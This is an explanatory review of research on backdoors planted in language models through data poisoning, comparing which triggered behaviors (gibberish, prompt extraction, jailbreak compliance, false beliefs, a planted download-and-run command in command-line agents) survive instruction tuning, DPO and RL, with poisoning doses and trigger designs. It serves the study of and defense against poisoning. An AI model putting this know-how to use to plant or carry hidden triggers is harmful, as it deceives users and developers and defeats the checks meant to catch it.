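# Which backdoored behaviors in base language models survive instruction tuning and safety training

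## Planted behaviors, post-training and what counts as survival

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker plants it by poisoning, which means adding examples of the unwanted behavior to the model's training text or altering the model itself. Developers unaware of the backdoor usually train the model further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, which removes some planted behaviors but not others.

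Backdoors that survive fine-tuning predate chat assistants. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in small pretrained models such as BERT and found that a rare nonsense word could still flip a text classifier's prediction after ordinary fine-tuning.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Pretraining starts from a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text gathered mostly from the web. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is prompted with the opening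 of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

Post-training covers everything between those two kinds of model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with the responses it wants and continues training the model to predict the next token, now in those responses. Instruction tuning is the most common form of SFT. The developer can also include polite refusals of harmful requests in the same dataset, which makes SFT the simplest kind of safety training too.

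Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike SFT, which only provides examples to imitate, DPO can also train a model to avoid a behavior if the rejected responses include examples of it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. PPO and GRPO are two algorithms for this. RL scores only what the model produces during training, so a behavior that never appears there never gets a low score. A backdoor may well never appear if the developer does not know its trigger.

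The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family whose every training stage is public. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, a shorter stage on long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RL. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so the distinction between base model and assistant is less clear than the names suggest. Lambert estimates that post-training took about 5% of the computation behind the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and describes a steep rise since. A behavior that survives light post-training might therefore be removed by a longer course of it.

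### Five target behaviors

The target behavior is whatever the planted data teach the model to do. Five targets account for most of the evidence on survival.

The crudest planted behavior is gibberish output. A user asks for a pancake recipe in a message that contains the trigger, and the model replies with random characters. In prompt extraction, the model repeats text it should keep private, such as when a shop's assistant recites its hidden instruction to mention the spring sale. In jailbreak compliance, the model carries out a request it would otherwise refuse, such as writing a cruel rhyme about a classmate. In insecure code generation, which Hubinger and colleagues planted in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the model writes code that works but is unsafe, such as a sign-up form that never checks what visitors type into it. In belief manipulation, the model asserts something false or slanted,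 such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

Belief manipulation usually has no trigger. Anyone who asks about the two mountains gets the wrong answer, so strictly speaking it is not a backdoor. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe such cases as having an "identity trigger", which leaves the input unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, define a trigger more broadly, as any condition on the input, including its theme, so a question about Everest would itself be the trigger. With no separate trigger to switch on and off, an experimenter has to compare questions on the poisoned topic with questions on other topics.

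The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens or examples that the attacker supplied, and it means little unless we know what it is a share of. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report poisoning 2% of their SFT refusal examples. That is 90 of 4,500 refusal examples, but under 0.4% of the full set of 24,500. In pretraining, the rate can also mislead because the same number of poisoned documents is a smaller share of a larger training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put the same 250 documents into training sets of different sizes. The documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

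The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the target behavior appears, and it depends on the scoring rule. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) score one response per test input. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw 32 responses per input and count a success if any contains the planted command, reasoning that a deployed system encounters its trigger many times. The second rule can produce a high ASR even when the behavior is rare, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

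### Three ways in

An attacker who can only publish text may try to get it into the pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, estimate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of one open pretraining corpus. The attacker cannot control when the poisoned documents appear in training, and does not know the model's design or how it will be post-trained. Any behavior the model learns from these documents must also survive the rest of pretraining.

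Planting a backdoor is far easier for someone who has the finished model. A short fine-tuning run on a concentrated set of poisoned examples can bring the behavior close to 100% success. Researchers often use this method because pretraining a model for each experiment is so expensive. The result is a doubtful stand-in for the effects of poisoned web data, because the planted behavior is the last thing the model learned and may be much stronger than anything scattered documents would leave behind.

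The remaining route is through third-party weights, where one party releases a model and another adapts it. Zhan and colleagues point to Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, which started from the weights of Kimi K2.5 and went through continued pretraining, a short SFT phase and large-scale RL. The case shows how ordinary this arrangement is, though nobody suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the threat as supply-chain model poisoning. It can involve the same fine-tuning as the previous route, but here the attacker wants the behavior to survive another developer's training and can prepare the weights for that before release. That developer may also train the model only for a task, with no safety training.

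### What a survival claim needs

A behavior survives if, after post-training, it appears measurably more often than in an unpoisoned control. To test for survival and determine what post-training changed, an experimenter needs to measure the rate of the target behavior with and without the trigger, both before and after post-training. The experimenter also needs the same four measurements from a control model that had the same training except for the poisoned data.

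The control matters because clean models sometimes show the "planted" behavior too. When Kurita and colleagues inserted their trigger words into negative film reviews, an unpoisoned classifier labelled 4.2% of them positive, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 4% in a poisoned model would not have been evidence of a backdoor. The background rate can be higher in generative models, since assistants without a backdoor also comply with some harmful requests and write some insecure code.

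Measuring how often the behavior appears without the trigger helps distinguish a backdoor from general damage to the model. Zhan and colleagues call this rate the false triggering rate. Souly and colleagues add a stricter check in some experiments by testing a string that resembles the trigger, to see whether the model has learned the exact pattern or reacts to any unusual string.

Of the four, the triggered rate before post-training is the hardest to measure. A base model has not learned to refuse, so a jailbreak backdoor has no refusal to override. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as their main target partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues, who planted four of the five behaviors during pretraining, could describe the base-model stage only through sample outputs.

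Even a properly measured score from before post-training can mislead. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models meant to become command-line agents, which carry out a user's requests by typing commands, and tested them after every stage. The base models hardly ever produced the planted command. After clean SFT, the largest model produced it at least once in 32 tries on 92% of prompts with one type of trigger. Clean SFT had not taught the command, since unpoisoned models never produced it and poisoned ones did so in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the chat format of the test prompts, which the base model did not yet know and learned during SFT. A low score before post-training may therefore mean that the test failed to trigger a behavior the model had already learned.

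The opposite mistake is to measure only after post-training. If a post-trained model ignores the trigger, it may never have learned the behavior, or post-training may have removed the behavior, or may have suppressed it in a way that further training can reverse. All three cases give an ASR near zero. Measuring ASR before post-training identifies the first case, with the caveat just given. Distinguishing removal from suppression requires a retraining test, in which the experimenter trains the model briefly on a few triggered examples and tracks how fast the behavior returns.

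| What happened | Triggered behavior before post-training | After post-training | Return under brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Absent | Absent | No faster than in a clean model |
| Removed | Present | Absent | No faster than in a clean model |
| Suppressed | Present | Absent | Faster than in a clean model |
| Survived | Present, or out of the test's reach | Present | Test not needed |

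The comparison with a clean model is essential because a clean model can also be taught the backdoor from scratch. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied methods that repair poisoned LoRA adapters, small sets of add-on weights that people share to customize a model, by editing them directly. One such edit cut ASR from 60.4% to zero. They then retrained on five poisoned examples. After one pass, most of the repaired models had an ASR between 91.7% and 100%, while a model never previously trained on the backdoor was still at zero. After two passes, that model had also reached 100%, so the test could no longer distinguish it from the repaired ones. Because the repairs were direct weight edits and not post-training, these results aren't direct evidence about SFT or RL, but they do show that an ASR of zero is weak evidence of removal.

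Sanderson and colleagues similarly conclude that alignment training deactivates but does not eliminate a jailbreak backdoor planted during SFT. In their experiments, clean DPO or clean PPO brought the backdoor's ASR close to zero. When the researchers also poisoned the reward model's data, the backdoor worked, although poisoning the reward data alone had little effect. This evidence falls slightly short of their conclusion because the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data in these runs. The experiment shows that later poisoning can build on an earlier backdoor, but not that the backdoor remains after clean training.

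### The explanation under test

A common explanation for the mixed results is that safety training removes only the behaviors that conflict with what it teaches. Safety data teach models to refuse harmful requests, so training on them should remove a planted tendency to comply. Hardly any safety data concern random characters, repeated prompts or the height of mountains, so planted behaviors involving these should survive. This explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which the jailbreak was the only one of four planted behaviors with no measurable effect after SFT and DPO.

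The distinction between behaviors that conflict with training and behaviors that training ignores is less clear than it sounds. Gibberish conflicts directly with the aims of instruction tuning, since every example in the data is a coherent answer. It counts as "ignored" only if one looks at safety data alone, or considers only triggered inputs, which no clean example contains. But clean data do not contain the jailbreak trigger either. If training on plain refusals removes compliance on triggered requests, its effect must have carried over from inputs without the trigger to inputs with it, and the explanation does not say why the same should not happen to gibberish. Unless "conflict" is defined in advance, the explanation can be made to fit any result.

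Two papers report results that run against the predicted pattern, since the backdoors that training addressed survived and those it did not address were lost. *Sleeper Agents* reported backdoors that persisted through safety training. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed backdoors that the data never contradicted. The second paper describes its own backdoor as outside the range of the clean data and the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors as within the range of the safety data. Scoring may explain part of the difference. *Sleeper Agents* tested for a short phrase or for vulnerable code of any kind, while the later paper used a stricter measure of success, which could count a damaged but partly intact backdoor as removed.

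## The pretraining experiment that compared four planted behaviors

Only one experiment has tested four of the five target behaviors with the same pretraining and post-training. Zhang and colleagues published it as a preprint in October 2024 and in revised form at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Gibberish, prompt extraction and belief manipulation survived, while jailbreak compliance did not. The models, amount of poison and clean training were the same for all four behaviors, so none of these can explain the difference. The poisoned conversations, test prompts and scoring rules did vary, which makes the jailbreak result harder to interpret.

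### One pipeline for four behaviors

The researchers used the public code for OLMo, an earlier generation of the Olmo 3 family, to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate model for each behavior at each size. Each pretraining run covered 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the open corpus used to train the original OLMo models. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the total, or 100 million tokens, and appeared at random points in training.

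All the poison consisted of demonstrations, which are sample conversations in which an assistant does what the attacker wants. Because an attacker cannot know which chat format a developer will later use to mark the user's and assistant's turns, the researchers wrote the conversations in the formats of five existing models and left out OLMo's own. To survive, a behavior had to outlast the clean training and carry over to a format absent from the poison.

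Post-training began with SFT on two public datasets, OpenAssistant for general conversations and HH-RLHF for safety examples. Each prompt in HH-RLHF has a preferred and a rejected reply. Some of the preferred replies are unsafe, so the researchers filtered them with Llama-Guard-2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets and compared the poisoned models with unpoisoned ones after each stage.

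The planned release of 105 saved models covers seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages, which works out to one run per combination. The results therefore include no estimate of how much they would change if someone repeated a run with the documents in a different order.

### Gibberish at very low doses

In the gibberish conversations, the assistant answered the trigger with a different string of random characters in every document. A model therefore had to learn that random characters of any kind follow the trigger, rather than memorize one string.

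For the test, the researchers took prompts from Unnatural Instructions, a collection of machine-written tasks, and added the trigger. They scored each reply by its perplexity under another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If that model gives the n tokens of a reply the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

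A reply whose every token had a probability of 1% would have a perplexity of exactly 100. Anything above 100 counted as gibberish.

After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their replies had the same perplexity as those of clean models, so the gibberish did not come from general damage to the models. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would not notice the problem.

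Zhang and colleagues used gibberish, the most potent of the four attacks, to look for the lowest poisoning rate at which a backdoor survives. They pretrained models of all five sizes again at rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. At 0.01%, the results resembled those at 0.1% for every size. The backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens in 100 billion.

That lower limit applies only to gibberish, since the other three behaviors were each tested at only one poisoning rate. The percentage may also not hold for larger training sets, because Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training data grow.

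Gibberish is also easy to learn and to score, because the model does not have to understand the request or write a coherent sentence, and any nonsense passes the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish documents before training, but they expect the extraction and belief documents, which are in ordinary English, to get past most filters.

### Prompt extraction

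In the extraction conversations, a user asked a question with the trigger, and the assistant repeated the question word for word. The test again used prompts from Unnatural Instructions, so the model had to repeat text that was not in the poisoned documents.

The leakage score is the length of the longest common subsequence of the prompt and the reply, divided by the length of the prompt. A common subsequence is a series of tokens that appear in both texts in the same order, but not necessarily side by side. If the prompt is "Translate this menu into French", the reply is "Translate the menu into French", and each word counts as a token, four of the prompt's five tokens appear in order in the reply, so the score is 80%. An ordinary assistant that restates a task before answering it would also score above zero.

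For each prompt, the researchers drew up to ten replies and kept the highest score, because an attacker can ask repeatedly. This raises the score of a backdoor that works only occasionally. If a model repeated the whole prompt in 10% of its replies, at least one of ten independent replies would do so about 65% of the time.

The experiment compared the trigger's effect on backdoored models with the effect of a handcrafted extraction prompt on clean models. Three of the same researchers had developed this prompt earlier to make models reveal their instructions. In the models with more than 1 billion parameters, the trigger leaked more of the instructions than the handcrafted prompt did, and its advantage grew as the number of samples increased. In the 604-million-parameter model, the handcrafted prompt worked better.

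This comparison shows whether poisoning is worth an attacker's effort. It tests survival less directly than giving the same trigger to a clean model would. A meaningless trigger should extract very little from a clean model, so the trigger's advantage over the handcrafted request in the larger models is good evidence that the behavior survived there. The smallest model's result is harder to interpret, because a backdoor could survive and still extract less than a well-designed request.

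A replication by Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), *Train Once, Answer All*, supplies the missing comparison, but only for base models. They ran ten unrelated experiments in a single pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. They included the extraction backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and the gibberish backdoor at 0.01%, each with its own trigger. Both triggers significantly affected the poisoned model but not a comparable clean model, and the two models behaved alike without a trigger. Extraction also worked in a 179-million-parameter version, so the weak result in Zhang and colleagues' smallest model may be due more to the strong comparison than to a failure to learn. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested their models before any post-training, so their results confirm that pretraining can plant these two behaviors but don't show whether the behaviors survive post-training.

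Of the four behaviors, only extraction appeared to get stronger with model size. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues suggested that larger models learn malicious patterns more readily. In the published version, they pointed instead to larger models' better instruction following. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The smaller models were also trained more thoroughly, because every model got the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 per parameter for the smallest and about 14 for the largest.

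### Shifted beliefs

The belief poison had no trigger and covered 100 comparisons. Fifty compared competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the researchers picked the favored product at random. The other fifty were factual, such as whether the Nile or the Yangtze is longer, and the poison always favored the wrong answer. For each comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 questions, each with one answer that matched the poison and one that contradicted it. They used 40 of these in the poisoned conversations and kept the other ten for the test.

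The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each of the two prepared answers, without having it generate text, and counted a success if the planted answer was more probable. They then compared the success rate with that of a clean model.

Poisoned models favored the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, and the preference persisted through SFT and DPO. The increases were moderate, at most about 25 percentage points on the published charts. The favored product was chosen at random, so a clean model should pick it about half the time, and even a perfect attack could have raised that rate by only about 50 points.

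The shift can appear in text that users see. In one sample printed in the paper, the 7-billion-parameter model after SFT and DPO describes Texas as slightly smaller than California and gives made-up figures for their areas. The paper does not report how often this happens.

Forty questions on each of 100 comparisons make 4,000 conversations, which had to fill a budget of 100 million tokens. That is 25,000 tokens per conversation, many times the length of a question and a short answer, so each conversation must have appeared hundreds of times unless the researchers wrote additional material. Each comparison received about 0.001% of all training tokens, which is also the lowest dose at which gibberish clearly survived. If the comparisons do not reinforce one another, an attacker promoting one product would therefore need a much smaller share of the training data than the study's 0.1%.

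### Why the jailbreak failed

For the jailbreak, each poisoned conversation paired a harmful request and the trigger with an answer that complied. The researchers tested the post-trained models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, with the trigger added. Llama-Guard-2 classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The poisoned models did not consistently give more unsafe replies than the clean models.

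Zhang and colleagues gave opposite explanations for this result in the two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they wrote that conventional safety fine-tuning "overwrites the backdoor", which supports the common explanation that safety training erased the one planted behavior it opposed. In the published version, they dropped this claim and stated that SFT and DPO were not the reason for the failure. They reported that at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the models could not reliably produce the jailbreak behavior even before safety training. They suspect that a jailbreak needs more poisoned examples than the other three behaviors, or a more capable model.

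If the published account is right, the model never properly learned the jailbreak behavior, so the result no longer supports the common explanation that safety training erased it.

The evidence for the published account is thin, however, because it consists only of sample outputs. The one printed jailbreak sample from a base model comes from the 7-billion-parameter model. It starts with a disclaimer about not knowing a good way to do what the user asks, followed by an analysis that makes little sense. A backdoor that never works could produce this reply, but so could one that works a fifth of the time. If the backdoor did sometimes work, clean training could have removed a weak but real behavior.

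Tests on base models can also miss behaviors that are present, as they did with Hu and colleagues' command-line agents. An unfamiliar chat format is less likely to explain the jailbreak sample, because Zhang and colleagues prompted the base models in the chat formats of the poisoned documents, which the models reproduced well. The triggered replies also did not become coherent after SFT, as they should have if the backdoor had only needed SFT to teach the model a new format.

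The poisoned models seem to have learned part of the behavior. After post-training, their replies to triggered prompts often broke down into disconnected phrases, while clean models gave readable answers to the same prompts. In one printed pair of replies to a request for help obtaining prescription drugs illegally, the clean model's reply disclaims expertise and suggests consulting a professional, while the poisoned model's is broken text with hints of unsafe advice. The trigger thus still affected replies after SFT and DPO, although the poisoned models never complied coherently.

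To comply with a harmful request after detecting the trigger, a model must override any tendency to refuse, work out what the user wants and write a usable answer to a request that may be unlike any in the poisoned documents. Producing gibberish requires none of this, and prompt extraction requires only copying. A weak model could quite plausibly learn to respond differently to the trigger without learning to give a coherent harmful answer.

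Another explanation is that the poisoned models had learned to comply, but safety training also taught them to refuse, and the conflict made their replies break down. The published samples fit this explanation too. Adding the trigger to harmless requests could help distinguish between the two. Refusal training is unlikely to affect those replies, so if they still broke down, poor learning would be the better explanation. Measuring unsafe replies in both clean and poisoned base models would also help.

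The scoring rule adds to the uncertainty. A safety classifier will probably label a string of disconnected phrases as safe because it contains no usable harmful advice, but the same reply might exceed a perplexity of 100 and so count as a success in the gibberish test. The published chart's scale runs to 60%, which suggests that clean models already gave unsafe replies fairly often and that a small increase would have been hard to see.

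Sanderson and colleagues showed that clean DPO can suppress a strong jailbreak backdoor. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after poisoned SFT, and clean DPO almost entirely stopped it. Their model had already learned to hold a conversation before the attack, and the poison came in a short, concentrated course of fine-tuning. The pretraining experiment never produced a strong jailbreak backdoor, so it could not test whether clean training would suppress one.

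The apparent conflict with Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* has a similar source. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues contrasted their failed jailbreak with the backdoors that survived safety training in *Sleeper Agents*. Those backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and the models had learned them thoroughly by the time safety training began. The backdoors also had different targets from the jailbreak. The two papers are compatible if a weakly learned jailbreak can fail even though a well-learned backdoor of another kind persists.

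### Shared prompts in the poison and the clean data

Two overlaps in the datasets may have affected how much clean training could do to remove the planted behaviors. Zhang and colleagues did not vary either overlap, so the effects described below are inferred from the experiment's design.

The harmful requests in the jailbreak poison came from HH-RLHF, which also supplied the safety examples for SFT and DPO. Clean training therefore paired the same kind of request, and perhaps some of the same requests, with safer replies and no trigger. It did not match the target of any other planted behavior as closely. DPO may have countered the jailbreak even more directly, because the unsafe answers in the poison apparently came from HH-RLHF too. If they included replies that the dataset marks as rejected, DPO made those answers less likely.

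Because of this overlap, a version of the common explanation could hold even if the models had partly learned the jailbreak. Safety training might have removed the behavior by supplying better answers to the same requests. If so, a jailbreak built from unrelated requests might have survived better.

Prompt extraction is a counterexample to the simplest form of this idea. Covering the same prompts without the trigger is evidently not enough to erase a backdoor. The poisoned conversations took their questions from OpenAssistant, which SFT and DPO also used. The poisoned data had taught the models to repeat these questions when the trigger was present, and clean training then taught them to answer questions from the same collection, but extraction survived, at least in the larger models.

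The researchers reported no consistent rise in unsafe replies after SFT or after DPO. Because the jailbreak poison had already failed before DPO began, differences in the rejected replies used for DPO cannot explain that failure. HH-RLHF's rejected replies include harmful compliance, the behavior that the jailbreak poison taught, while OpenAssistant's less preferred replies are unlikely to include many that merely repeat the question. DPO therefore had examples of the jailbreak behavior to train against and probably very few of extraction.

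Poor learning is a simpler explanation for both overlaps. In the printed samples from before post-training, extraction worked almost perfectly, but the jailbreak did not work at all. A new run could test this by taking the jailbreak requests from a dataset not used in the clean training. If unsafe replies stayed at the control level, the overlap would no longer be a plausible cause.

### Four scores on four scales

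The behaviors cannot be strictly ranked from these scores by how well they survived, such as with gibberish first and jailbreak compliance last, because each behavior had its own test and standard of success.

| Planted behavior | Scoring rule | Comparison | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Reply has a perplexity above 100 | Clean model with the trigger | Up to 100% of prompts |
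| Prompt extraction | Share of the prompt repeated, best of up to ten replies | Clean model with a handcrafted request | Higher leakage in the larger models |
| Belief manipulation | Planted answer is more probable than the alternative | Clean model with the same question | Consistent increase of at most about 25 points |
| Jailbreak compliance | Classifier labels the reply unsafe | Clean model with the trigger | No consistent increase |

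The four behaviors' scores measure different things, and the tests differ in difficulty. A gibberish rate of 80% would mean that four in five replies were nonsense. A leakage score of 80% could mean that every best reply repeated most of its prompt, or that four in five repeated all of it and the rest none. A belief score of 80% could only be interpreted by comparing it with the clean model's rate. Changing a scoring rule could also change how the behaviors rank. For example, the jailbreak test would have detected rare successes more easily if it had kept the most harmful of ten replies, as the extraction test kept the most revealing one.

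The likelihood test used for beliefs is easier to pass than a test of sampled text, because the planted answer only has to become more likely than one alternative. In sampled text, it competes with everything else the model could write. Suppose a clean model gives the sentence that favors HP a probability of two in a billion and the sentence that favors Epson three in a billion. If poisoning raises the probability of the HP sentence to four in a billion, that counts as a success. A user would still almost never see either sentence, and the model's typical answer might be that both brands make good printers.

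The form of the test may also have helped, because its planted answers came from the same generator as those in the poison and probably resembled them in wording. A model trained on sentences favoring HP could assign a higher probability to a similar new sentence without favoring HP more generally. To find out whether users would notice the change, one could sample free-form answers and count how many recommend each brand.

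The likelihood test can also miss a large effect. If poisoning raised the planted answer's probability from a thousandth of the alternative's to nine tenths of it, the score for that question would not change. The reported increases therefore measure only how often poisoning changed which answer was more likely, not how far the average preference moved.

Measuring likelihood can reveal a preference even in a model too weak to write a good answer. The researchers could have measured how much the jailbreak trigger raised the probability of a prepared harmful answer, before and after safety training. That would have shown whether the models had learned some tendency to comply that never appeared in their replies. It would not have shown that the jailbreak worked, but it would have made the jailbreak results easier to compare with the belief results.

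### A short run and light post-training

The models were trained on about 5% of the data in a full OLMo run and were correspondingly weak. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% across eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of that size and 56% for the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model. It scored 25% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, which is about what guessing among four options would produce. The smallest model averaged 47%, so the five model sizes differed much less in ability than in parameter count.

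This weakness matters most for the jailbreak, which depends more than the other behaviors on writing a coherent answer. A full run at the same poisoning rate would also include about twenty times as many poisoned tokens. More capable models and more poisoned examples could both make the jailbreak easier to learn, so Zhang and colleagues left open whether it would work at a larger scale. The effect of a longer run on the three behaviors that survived is harder to predict. The additional poisoned data might strengthen them, but all the runs in the experiment were the same length.

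The clean training was also light, with SFT and DPO on two public datasets and no reinforcement learning. Unlike Olmo 3, the models had no later stage of pretraining on selected material. The results therefore show only whether behaviors survived this particular training. The tests also covered only what a chatbot writes. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier pretraining studies, including this one, left open whether a planted action could survive agent training and then run on a real system.

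## Pretraining experiments on dose, wording and beliefs

In pretraining experiments since Zhang and colleagues', researchers have varied the number of poisoned documents and how those documents express the behavior. One experiment tested a planted behavior in a working agent, and others planted general dispositions or beliefs without triggers.

### How many documents gibberish needs

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker must poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and received about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as many tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training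 set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

They scored the backdoor by giving each base model the opening of an ordinary document, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of its continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the smallest one, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

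The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so the failed dose was about 168,000 tokens and the successful one 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly survived SFT and DPO at a dose of a million tokens. If the two experiments are comparable, the dose needed for a backdoor to survive light post-training is at most about six times the dose needed for the model to learn it.

That comparison is indirect, because Souly and colleagues did not post-train these 72 models, and they say they did not assess whether such backdoors persist through realistic safety training. The 250-document threshold applies to planting a gibberish backdoor in a base model. Nobody has shown that a backdoor planted with so few documents persists in a finished assistant.

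### A backdoor that fades at different speeds

Souly and colleagues tracked another backdoor through further pretraining on clean data. Its trigger makes a model switch from English to German. To save compute, they resumed pretraining Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point with poisoned batches mixed in. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they removed the poison and continued training for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

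The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spaced the poisoned data. Backdoors trained on three schedules all reached nearly 100% and then declined along different curves. One fell faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so ranking them from a single measurement could give the wrong order. With only three curves, the researchers did not try to explain which schedules produce the longest-lasting backdoors.

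In a related run, they poisoned Pythia near the end of its pretraining. During the clean training that followed, the attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The backdoor also became more precise. Just after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German at strings that only resembled the trigger, but it almost stopped doing so as clean training continued. This made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

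A small additional test came closer to safety training. The researchers collected 2,000 German questions with English answers as a stand-in for training against the planted behavior. After 250 short steps on these examples, the poisoned Pythia model's ASR was close to zero, whether or not it had been instruction-tuned first. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the same backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the ASR below 30%.

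This result supports the common explanation that training removes a behavior when the training examples discourage it. Brief training on examples that discouraged German answers weakened the backdoor more than billions of tokens of neutral text did, and the effect carried over to English prompts with the trigger. But a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to collect such examples.

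Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and then fine-tuned it further on harmless instructions only. After 100,000 harmless examples, the ASR was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The later data contained no refusals, so enough unrelated training can evidently remove even a jailbreak, which according to the common explanation only safety data should remove.

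### A planted command in a working agent

Hu and colleagues planted a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. SFT used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, plus 15,000 safe replies from HH-RLHF. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe replies, and GRPO used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

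The study compared two triggers. The rare-string trigger is a run of unusual characters that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary-string trigger is a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker inserting it.

They also compared poison made of demonstrations, like those of Zhang and colleagues, with declaration poison. Declaration poison is ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that states the link between trigger and command as a fact.

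With declaration poison and the ordinary-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent had an ASR of 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. With the rare-string trigger, the ASR was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The table gives the final rates for every combination, averaged over three runs. In each cell, the first number is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the command, and the number in parentheses is the share of all responses that contained it.

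| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, ordinary string | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Declaration, rare string | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Demonstration, ordinary string | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Demonstration, rare string | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

DPO's small effect is unsurprising, since its preference pairs were about safe conversation and it ran for less than half an hour, compared with days of pretraining. GRPO also had little chance to remove the behavior, because the poisoned models did not produce the command on ordinary tasks.

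Larger models had higher success rates wherever the backdoor worked. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but they may instead have learned it better to begin with. These rates are averages, and runs that differed only in their random seed varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with declaration poison and the ordinary-string trigger, the final rate was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another.

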